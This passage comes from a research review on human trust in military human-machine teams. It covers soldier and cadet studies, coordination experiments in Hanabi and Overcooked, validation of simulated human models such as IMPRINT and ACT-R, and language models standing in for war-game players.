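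Testers should also measure how long people take to intervene and compare it with the time the real task allows. Johnson's crews had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure, and the researchers recorded only whether they succeeded. A crew that needed six minutes could pass such a test, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most. The section on AI fighter pilots describes how researchers have begun to measure pilots' trust in flight.

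These measures need errors that the testers know about. Such errors are easy to arrange in a laboratory but hard in a field exercise, where soldiers may have time only for a questionnaire.

### Soldiers in live exercises and a virtual copy

The Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust in 2023, and the behavioural laboratory at the US Army's armaments centre at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, took on the part about armed robots and drones. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. The machines included drones that could drop munitions and a four-legged robot that carried a gun.

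Researchers spent a month with soldiers who were learning to use new systems, from before their training until after mock battles against an opposing force. Operators wore body cameras and audio recorders, commanders wore audio recorders, and the researchers filmed the planning and the reviews afterwards. In one group, eleven members of a platoon answered trust questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, and again after the platoon and company missions.

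The team then built a virtual environment with the same terrain, controllers and weapons. They added the mistakes soldiers and machines had made in the earlier events, and measured how 26 soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment. This is close to what validating a human model requires, because the field events show which errors happen and the virtual copy lets researchers repeat them with each soldier. But the soldiers still know that nobody will die, and even the field battles used simulated munitions.

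Real equipment also had unscripted failures. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. At another, the armed robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers finished a round of practice with it.

The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little field experience. With advice from soldiers at West Point, the US Army's academy, the team asked whether a soldier would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire or guarding a flank. Its analysis of the answers from three of the events sorted the questions into four groups. One concerned whether the machine followed the plan and worked, another its dangers, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and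 colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once.

The team deserves credit for publishing this, because many experiments use an existing questionnaire without ever checking whether it suits their participants. The recordings may be more valuable, but the team was still analysing them in 2025, so the project has so far contributed more to methods than to knowledge of how soldiers' trust changes.

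### What officer cadets expect of armed robots

In early 2019, researchers surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports how willing the trainees were to deploy in a team with robots at each of four levels of independence.

When a human controlled every function, only 3.3% of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6% for a robot that could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself under human control. Support fell to 51.7% when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force in defined areas. For a fully autonomous weapon, 41.9% of Navy trainees, 48.2% of Army trainees and 50% of Air Force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

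Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would not deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons, but their own figures, weighted by the size of each service's group, put the share at about 47%. The claim could be true only if they included people who were unsure, whom they elsewhere count among those expressing discomfort. A safer reading is that these trainees were deeply divided.

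The answers also depend on wording. Some trainees objected to descriptions that fit equipment already in service, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt they would refuse to serve with that equipment in practice. They cite a 2016 study of the US public by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones.

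Such a survey is a good guide to what will worry people about a new machine. More than 80% of the trainees called safety and accurate targeting important risks, while only about a quarter thought lower costs an important benefit, so an instructor who wants to win them over should talk about accuracy rather than cost. Stated attitudes may also help predict whether soldiers will leave a new machine unused. Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant distrusts an armed robot, the platoon will probably distrust it too and may leave it behind. This is plausible, but the survey did not follow the trainees into their units to test it.

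The survey of cadets cannot predict whether the same people will notice when a robot picks the wrong target. The cadets were judging a sentence about a robot, with no record of its successes and failures, and those who were wary could become complacent after months of using a machine that gave correct answers. Soldiers also rarely choose what they deploy with, so an unwilling officer may end up relying on the machine anyway. Data on people who have worked with such systems remain scarce. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) still drew on a survey of cadets when they wrote about how automated combat affects military personnel.

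## AI partners in the games Hanabi and Overcooked

Computer scientists use two cooperative games, the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, to study what happens when software has learned to work with the wrong kind of partner. The drone-crew experiment could not test this because its pilot was scripted. In the games, every team gets a score, and researchers can swap partners while keeping everything else the same. The US military has paid for some of this work.

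### Self-play and the lever game

Many game-playing programs, usually called agents, learn by self-play. The agent controls all the players, tries out moves and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its moves) until the score stops rising. Self-play has produced agents that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. In those games, an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the agent.

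In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can harm the team. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a small example in which an agent takes a path that would earn the team 8 points with a perfect partner. The partner makes a mistake, and the team gets 1 point, the worst result in the game. Training an agent with copies of itself, known as self-play, therefore builds in the assumption that a human partner will do exactly what the agent would do, even if no designer wrote that down.

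*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get that lever's reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to pick one particular 1.0 lever, and which of the nine it learns is random. It then scores 1.0 every time it plays with its copy. In cross-play, where agents from separate training runs are tested together, two agents have a one in nine chance of having learned the same lever, so pairs average about 0.11.

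Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains agents to choose it by shuffling the lever labels during training, so an agent can't rely on "lever 4" when its partner's lever 4 may be a different one. Self-play maximizes the expected score J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of policies, while other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged.

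| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A developer who tested each agent only with its own copy would pick the wrong one. But other-play also assumes that its partner reasons the same way, and many people facing a row of real levers might just pull the first.

### From copies to people in Hanabi

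Hanabi players lay down cards in five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5, and can score at most 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a scarce token to give a hint, which identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, which requires a shared convention.

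Self-play agents develop their own conventions. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, the first agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the second agent took it as a signal to play its second card. The researchers also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent.

| Agent | With its own copy | With separately trained versions | With people |
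|---|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| Self-play with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-play with the same extra task | 24.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 |

The extra task was to predict which of the agent's own cards were safe to play or discard. People lost all three lives in 85% of their games with the self-play agent and 45% with the other-play agent. Cross-play is an easy way to catch the worst failures, such as the 2.5 in the first row. It is much less reliable for predicting how an agent will do with people, since the last two agents were about one point apart in cross-play but more than six apart with human partners.

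### Training with a model of human players

Carroll and colleagues tried giving the agent a better model of people. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver as many soups as they can. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a program to imitate the players. One agent then trained with this imitation. Others trained by self-play or in a group of agents.

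Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In some layouts it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave in. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and waited for someone to collect soup from it while their human partner was filling the bottom one.

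An agent can also perform badly if it relies too heavily on its model of human behavior. In two layouts, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner, a program that works out a near-perfect sequence of moves given what its partner will do. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used a model trained on other games from the same pool of players.

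The advantage of the human model was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen the self-play agents insisted on one route to the serving hatch even when somebody stood in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation never learned, so tests with it probably made self-play look worse than it was. (The next section deals with simulated people as a way of evaluating military designs.)

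The human model may have helped because it added variety, rather than because it resembled a human. It was more erratic than a trained agent, so its partner had to cope with more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to test whether variety was enough. Jha and colleagues later did roughly that. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a self-play agent trained on many different kitchens worked well with new human partners. A realistic human model may therefore be one of several good remedies.

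### A partner people disliked

In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force asked whether people also like playing with a learned agent. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, they had 29 people play three games with Hu's other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Nobody knew which partner was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

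Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly, but with 29 players and a game that depends heavily on the deal, that doesn't prove the two were equally good. Players clearly preferred SmartBot, and they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Opinion was split only on mental workload, partly because some players had given up on the learned agent and stopped trying. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

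One player scored 70 out of 75 with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Two other players with very high scores did the same. If those scores were representative, these players trusted the better partner less, which could lead to disuse in a fielded system.

The 19 players who described themselves as experienced gave the harshest ratings. Novices rated the two agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves don't fit any pattern they know. Siu told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news office that this could matter in missile defence, where an AI adviser's users might have 25 years of experience.

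### The larger follow-up

The same group then tested eight agents with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated them on teamwork, trust and predictability. Game score correlated only weakly with the rating (0.35). Excluding an agent that moved at random lowered the correlation to 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people rated the other agents.

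In the follow-up, unlike in the 2021 study, SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings, possibly because most players in the first study were experienced, and they were the ones who disliked the learned agent. People do not object to learned partners as such, since some of the best-rated partners in the follow-up were also learned. Those partners had trained by "off-belief learning", which discourages secret conventions by having the agent interpret its partner's moves only through what they reveal about the cards, or through simple reasoning built on that.

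Players objected to obvious blunders. They could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to know that the card could not be played. The paper estimates that discarding a playable card in one more move out of 100 would lower an agent's score by nine points on the 35-point teamwork scale. That estimate goes beyond the data, because none of the serious agents discarded playable cards in more than about one move in 200.

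The laboratory's own assumption that agents that play well with unfamiliar agents will also cooperate well with people failed too. In an earlier project, its researchers had created Any-Play, a method in which an agent learns to recognise different playing styles in its training partners. They tested it with more than 100 unfamiliar Hanabi agents and, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported, regarded such tests as the best available predictor of cooperation with people. In the 2025 study, Any-Play was among the best at playing with unfamiliar agents, but people gave it low ratings. Across the serious agents, the score with unfamiliar agents had no significant relationship with people's ratings.

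### Predicting and being predictable

Hanabi and Overcooked show how a machine's predictability, its ability to predict its user and the team's success can each occur without the others. Discussions of human-machine teams often treat all three as the same thing.

In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, people could easily predict the inflexible agent after making a few soups with it. The agent predicted people poorly, and the team did reasonably well only because the person adjusted to it. In Hanabi, some players couldn't make sense of the learned agent even when the team was scoring almost perfectly.

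A person's ability to predict the agent and the agent's ability to predict the person can be improved separately. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows and icons to the Overcooked screen to show where the AI cook will probably go next. This could make the agent easier to predict without changing how it plays. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that predicts what the person will do. If the person is about to deliver a finished soup, the agent starts on the next one. In all five kitchens, the full agent scored higher on average with real people than versions that made weaker use of prediction.

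Zhang and colleagues found that their agent's team scored higher when the agent predicted its human partner's movements more accurately, but they caution that skilled players may simply be easier to predict. An agent that predicts well and adapts quickly could also become harder for the person to follow, as Klein and colleagues warned about adaptive machines in general.

A team's score can stay steady while the division of work changes. In an Overcooked study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI partner tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the score. This shift hardly matters in a game, but in a military team it could lead to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

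### Training with many partners

Developers often prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with many different ones. In fictitious co-play, they first train several self-play agents separately so that the agents develop different habits. They also save copies of each agent from early and midway through training to stand in for less skilled players. A new agent then learns to work with all of them.

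Variety among an agent's training partners helps only if it includes what people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup with an agent trained by fictitious co-play. The agent's training partners had different habits, but they all pursued the highest score using onions, so the agent drops onions into the person's pot and ruins the soup.

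Zhang and colleagues, partly funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They recruited 73 people online to play a short game with each of six agents. Their agent scored highest, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, although it had never trained in either of the study's two kitchens. Its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported.

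*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one Overcooked kitchen, 25 users scored higher with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions than the average with an expert human partner. Such results depend on the test. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another form of partner variety with 40 people and found that teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which it attributed to differences in the players' experience.

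### Cyclone and copies of human players

Nick Kantack of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, took a more direct approach and copied a person. Kantack's Hanabi agent, Cyclone, started with a list of what Kantack considered when choosing a card, such as collecting hint tokens, and how much weight each consideration got. Those weights didn't fit 500 of Kantack's real moves, so the software changed them. The resulting model matched Kantack's decisions 70% of the time, and Cyclone played just over 500,000 games with copies of that model.

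Cyclone won an in-house contest in which four agents each teamed up with people. According to Johns Hopkins APL, it averaged a higher score than all-human teams, but the laboratory's announcement doesn't include the scores. Because Cyclone was a copy of one enthusiast, it may not have suited other players well. The APL team later added the moves of 10,000 online players, which it says made Cyclone much better at playing with people.

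The change of weights is probably the more useful finding for military designers. Kantack knew the game well and wanted the model to be right, but still misjudged their own play. Designers often build a human model by asking experienced operators how they work. Cyclone suggests that designers should check those answers against a record of what the operators do.

AI agents that copy human players are also limited by their training data. Siu and colleagues (2025) point out that records of games between people probably don't capture how someone plays after losing trust in an AI partner. An agent trained on these records would be least prepared for a person who has stopped taking its hints seriously.

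### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so they might guess human conventions better than an agent that starts from nothing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine simple games that models played with each other. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

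Removing the wall always earns 5 points. The light earns 10 if Alice and Bob read it the same way and loses 10 if they don't, so it averages zero points between strangers with no convention. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light anyway, with "on" meaning cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning dog. Some much smaller models removed the wall. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%.

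Newer models do far better when they have time to experiment. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a game-playing program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. They then paired programs from separate sessions. In one kitchen of a harder version of Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their copies and 36 with separately trained partners. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their copies and 191 with programs from other sessions. This removes much of the gap that the lever game illustrates, at least between AI partners.

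The models could also follow written conventions. Chirra and colleagues gave some of them a guide that Hanabi players use, then tested the resulting programs with a bot that plays by the same guide. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 without the guide and 20.3 with it, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The best off-belief agent scored about 5. With other bots, trained on records of human games, the guide slightly lowered Claude's score, from 19.3 to 18.2, and the off-belief agent scored 19.7. How good an agent seemed with "human-like" partners thus depended heavily on which bot stood in for the human.

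No people took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world. Language models also share much of their training material, which may help them guess each other's conventions in a way that a person can't.

### Card games, civilians and short acquaintance

Hanabi differs from combat in ways that may affect trust. Its rules forbid players from clearing up a misunderstanding by asking. Nobody gets hurt, and a player usually sees a mistake at once, when the wrong card is played. A Patriot crew could go for years without seeing the computer mislabel an aircraft. This difference in how visible mistakes are may explain why Hanabi players distrusted a partner that often scored well, while Patriot crews trusted a system that could be badly wrong. The games are therefore poor evidence on whether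 soldiers will trust a machine too much or too little.

The problem in the lever game can arise whenever partners must pick the same one of several equally good options, such as which way two approaching aircraft should turn. Armed forces already settle many such choices with written procedures. The Hanabi guide suggests that software can learn from these too, so the problem is likely to come from habits that nobody wrote down.

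The players were civilians, many of them students or people who do paid online tasks. Soldiers have more practice following shared procedures and less freedom to stop working with a partner they dislike. Most experiments also used pairs, while military crews are often larger. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one AI, but had only 30 participants in total.

The most serious limitation is probably that players had little time with their partners. Players in the state-blocking study had 60-second rounds, and the 94 Hanabi players in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had two rounds with each partner. Human Hanabi partners usually agree on conventions before they start and discuss their mistakes afterwards. Scores in the 2021 study rose as people played more, and the CoGrid researchers saw pairs of people improve gradually over repeated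 games. With weeks of practice, a crew might learn to work around a machine that had a poor model of them. But the crew would be adapting to the machine, and might have to start again whenever an update changed how the machine behaved.

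## Simulated soldiers in design and testing

Researchers who train a Hanabi agent with simulated partners can check the result with real players, but military designers often can't test with real crews, so they use computer models of people. Trained crews are few and busy, and someone has to decide how many people a system needs, or what each of them will do, before there is anything for a crew to try.

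Simulated people can also be tested quickly. In an afternoon, a simulated crew could work through the 30,000 radar tracks needed to study very rare errors. But the number of errors it caught would depend on what its programmers had assumed about crews.

*Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) describes models that run inside a machine, so that a robot can predict what its partner will do or infer what the partner wants. It also describes models that engineers run outside the machine to test a design.

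### Four levels of validation

A model of a soldier can be right in some ways and wrong in others, so calling it "validated" means little unless people say what they compared with what. *Methodological Issues and Approaches*, a chapter of a 1998 US National Research Council report, distinguishes checking that a model is reasonable from comparing it statistically with real data. It also distinguishes relative predictions from absolute ones. A model used only to predict which of two designs is faster can give times that are all too short, as long as they rise and fall with the real ones. But the times themselves must be right if the model is used to predict whether a crew can act within ten seconds.

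| Level | What the tester shows | What a designer can do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible | Experts and earlier research support its assumptions | Explore ideas and decide what to test |
| Ranks conditions correctly | It puts designs or conditions in the same order as real people do | Choose between designs like those compared |
| Predicts sizes | Its times, error rates or scores match people's | Set crew sizes and time limits for that task |
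| Predicts new situations | Forecasts made beforehand hold for new people and conditions | Rely on it before a trial, within the range tested |

Engineers can also adjust a model until it matches the results of an experiment. This is a normal part of building a model, but the match doesn't count as a prediction, because the engineers already knew the results.

### Adding up times and workload

IMPRINT is a US Army tool for building task-network models. An analyst breaks a job into small steps and links them in the order they can happen. The analyst gives each step a duration, a chance of success and scores for how heavily it loads each of seven channels, such as sight, hearing, speech and thought. The software supplies standard durations for actions like walking ten feet. It then runs through the network and calculates the total time and the workload at each moment. Analysts can add "stressors",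 such as heat, protective clothing or 92 hours without sleep, which slow the steps or make them fail more often.

Adams and DeLoach (2012), in *Human-Robot Teams Informed by Human Performance Moderator Functions*, tested IMPRINT's predictions with people, which is done less often than it should be. In their first experiment, 28 volunteers played survivors of a chemical or similar attack and sorted six medical mannequins, representing other casualties, by how urgently they needed treatment. Half the volunteers took instructions from a person over a radio and half from a robot, whose speech an experimenter controlled.

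The model did fairly well. It predicted that volunteers would have a lower workload with the robot, and they did. Its time per casualty was within one standard deviation of the volunteers' average in eight cases out of eleven, whichever partner they had. This is a lenient test, however, because a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, so a prediction can pass and still be clearly wrong about the average.

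In the second experiment, 36 people each searched a university building with a human or robot partner after a bomb threat, and each pair decided together what to do about suspicious objects. The two versions of the model differed only in that the robot spoke about 1.3 times and moved about 1.5 times more slowly than a person.

IMPRINT predicted that people would react to an out-of-place object 1.41 seconds after it came into view, whether their partner was a human or a robot. On average they took 5.97 seconds with a human partner and 15.32 seconds with a robot. Part of the error arose because the built-in figure left out the time people need to recognise an object, but that doesn't explain why they were so much slower with a robot. Adams and DeLoach suggest that the volunteers may have had too little to do, paid more attention to the robot than to the room, or relied on it to find things,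 but the experiment couldn't show which explanation was right.

They also count the result with human partners as a good prediction, because 5.97 seconds was not significantly different from 1.41. But reaction times varied so much that even a fourfold error could fail to reach statistical significance. The same team had used the same tool to predict workload acceptably for the casualty task, but its workload predictions for the search were significantly too high.

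The team then used these results to write a new reaction-time component, which would have to be tested on new volunteers. They also added a stressor for fading attention and simulated a four-hour search, in which the searcher found 7.6% fewer objects. That figure is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody appears to have had real people search for four hours.

### A simulated commander of robot operators

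A cognitive architecture simulates the mental steps in a task and how long they take. ACT-R, one of the most widely used, represents a person's knowledge as a store of facts and a set of if-then rules. Cassenti and Schaefer, in *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, used it to study a job the US Army was only considering, in which an officer would send several robot operators to look for roadside bombs and then decide whether a convoy should change its route.

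Sixteen civilian employees first did a version of this job on a computer. The researchers sometimes limited the employees' time and sometimes the bandwidth, which delayed images and distorted video. They then revised an earlier ACT-R model to match what the employees had done. In the model, a written report from a robot operator adds 15 points of evidence for a clue such as disturbed earth, and a still image adds 45. The simulated officer accepts up to two clues and decides that there is a bomb if their combined strength passes a fixed threshold. Feedback after each trial raises or lowers the strength of individual clues.

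Correlations between the model's results and the employees' ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. Cassenti and Schaefer conclude that the model's steps probably match people's mental processes, but the correlations are weaker evidence than that suggests, because many of the model's numbers came from the same experiment. For example, the employees sent no robot 13% of the time, so the programmers gave the model a 13% chance of sending none. For the trust rating, the model drew a random number from 0 to 100 and added a constant. The constant was higher when bandwidth was unlimited because the employees had reported more trust then, so a good match on trust reflects the choice of constants.

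Under time pressure, the employees were right 61% of the time with limited bandwidth and 72% with full bandwidth, while the model's accuracy rose only from 63% to 66%. The researchers suggest that the employees' improvement may have been due to chance, which is possible with 16 people. But someone deciding whether to pay for more bandwidth would want a new experiment, because the benefit was much larger for the employees than for the model.

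### A simulation of trust

Some models simulate trust itself. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, describes an agent-based model, in which simulated individuals follow simple rules and the researcher observes how the group behaves. In a typical run, five people and five robots work for about 33 simulated hours. Each person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which rises when a robot succeeds and falls when it fails. The robots' messages and openness about their actions also affect the score.

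Kalluri checked the model against a meta-analysis that statistically combined many studies of what affects people's trust in robots. A simulated correlation passed if it fell inside the meta-analysis's 95% confidence interval.

| Influence on trust | Published correlation | Simulated correlation | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's reliability | 0.60 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Robot's transparency | 0.45 | 0.38 | Yes |
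| Robot's communication | 0.45 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Robot's warmth | 0.45 | 0.34 | No |
| Person's expertise | 0.27 | 0.14 | No |
| Amount of joint work | 0.27 | 0.39 | No |
| Person's tendency to trust | 0.22 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Person's time with robots | 0.22 | 0.06 | No |

Four of the eight influences passed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. So the model can partly rank conditions, but it is unreliable about the sizes of their effects. The agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence because Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust rises and falls. The eight influences also share only five published estimates, since the meta-analysis gives one figure for all of a robot's attributes and one for a person's characteristics.

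A designer could reasonably conclude from the model that making the robot more reliable will probably do more for trust than choosing users who are trusting by nature, though the meta-analysis already shows this. The model would be more useful for choices that the published studies don't cover, but it has performed poorly on those. It gives joint work and transparency almost the same effect on trust, whereas transparency matters a good deal more in the published studies. A team that used the model to choose between a clearer display and more joint exercises could easily choose wrongly.

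The model also failed a test of how trust falls. Studies have found that a failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it, and Kalluri built this into the rules. Yet over whole runs, the simulated people lost only 0.31 points of trust for each point they gained. Kalluri interprets this as a finding about when the published pattern holds, since reliable robots rarely fail. But rare failures can't fully explain the result. When robots were only 30% reliable, failures should have outnumbered successes by more than two to one. Since each failure also had a larger effect, losses should have been about three times the gains, but they were only about half the gains. Something else in the model must have raised trust, most likely the robots' messages, and nobody has checked whether such messages reassure real people as easily.

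The final trust scores mostly reflect the starting values Kalluri chose. Simulated people with unreliable robots started at 70 and ended at 73, the highest final score, while those with highly reliable robots started at 20 and ended at 38, the lowest. This headline result is therefore poor evidence that real teams would overtrust a bad robot.

Another recent proposal, *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025), models an officer and an AI adviser who learn from each other, but includes no comparison with people. Equations describe how six quantities, including trust and the officer's workload, change over time. For instance, the rate at which the AI gains authority is k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ, where T is trust, S is how far the officer and the AI share a picture of the situation, and σ is uncertainty in the environment.

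The only test simulated one invented operation, a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, for which the pair had to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. The values were set by hand. The simulated plan was acceptable for only 44% of the planning hour, so the model's output was to delay, abort or replan. Maathuis and Cools call the model effective because its results matched what they would expect from doctrine, such as taking authority away from the AI when uncertainty is high.

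But they wrote that behaviour into the equation, so its appearance in the output is no evidence about officers. Their numbers don't even guarantee it. With the values at the start of the simulation (k₁ = 0.45, k₂ = 0.35, k₃ = 0.25, T = 0.40 and S = 0.25), the first two terms add up to about 0.27. If uncertainty jumped from 0.35 to 1, the last term would subtract only 0.25, and the AI would go on gaining authority. The model may still help people discuss what such a team should do. But only real participants can provide results like those of a rescue experiment that Maathuis and Cools themselves cite, in which people came to understand their robot partner better but the team did not necessarily perform better.

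### Machines that infer what people believe

A robot can also use a model of its human partner during a mission. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants "theory of mind". In 2011, Laura Hiatt, Anthony Harrison and Greg Trafton of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a robot with a version of this ability. When a teammate does something unexpected, the robot simulates that person several times with different beliefs to find which beliefs would lead to that action. Suppose a soldier turns left when the plan says right. If the simulated soldier turns left only when unaware of the latest orders, the robot can mention those orders to the real one.

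In the laboratory's experiment, people rated this robot a more natural and intelligent teammate than one that said nothing or one that only pointed out the discrepancy. That is encouraging, but the ratings don't measure how often the robot would guess a real soldier's beliefs correctly.

A much larger programme, DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (ASIST), measured this kind of accuracy. It aimed to build agents that could infer what human partners know and want, predict their needs and offer help. The researchers used a rescue task in the video game Minecraft. In the first study, 57 people played alone, and the researchers compared AI agents with human observers and with the correct answers. Huang et al. (2023) explain that human performance shows roughly what it is reasonable to expect from a machine. Only three of the six agents made inferences that could be compared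 with the observers'.

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the second study, which had 64 teams of three. Players searched a damaged building, cleared rubble and treated victims, and each had a map with different parts missing. They could leave numbered blocks as messages. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", but the third player's key reversed these meanings, and nobody told the team. An agent therefore had to work out that this player would misread a teammate's block, and predict whether the player would enter the room.

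Six agents and a few human observers judged what the team's final score would be in each of the same 24 games, which map each player had, what each player thought the blocks meant, and who would enter a room. The developers had not seen these games, so the agents were making real predictions, though the building and the sort of player were not new.

The agents beat guessing in nearly every case, but the human observers ranked first on all four measures, while the agents' average rank was 4.2. On scores that mostly ran from 0 to 1, the observers beat guessing by 0.47 on average and the agents by 0.35. The agents were furthest behind on the two measures that involved false beliefs. The comparison was slightly uneven because the observers watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents mainly received a stream of game data.

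In the third study, agents gave advice to teams made up of an engineer, a medic and a transporter. Each team played two 17-minute trials, according to *TRIBE* (2026), which reuses the recordings. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that advice helped when it gave the right person factual information at the right moment. Messages meant only to motivate people made teams perform worse.

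*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that an agent could handle ASIST's tasks, perhaps even best, without reasoning about minds. An agent that knows where the victims are can give useful directions whatever the medic believes. The objection is weaker for the numbered blocks, where beliefs did matter, but the agents also did worst there compared with people. A machine's success at predicting the score therefore gives a designer little reason to expect that it will notice when a crew has misunderstood something.

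### Language models as officers

Language models can quickly simulate people whose time is expensive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a war game in 48 teams about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and planned a response.

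Three OpenAI models, all now old, simulated teams in the same game. The researchers compared how often humans and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions.

| Simulated by | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 |

The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, so greater capability does not necessarily make a model a better stand-in. The mismatches also concerned decisions that would matter to a commander. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon.

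The simulated discussions were worse than the choices. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up, but because the players all behaved alike, running more games reveals little about how real officers differ.

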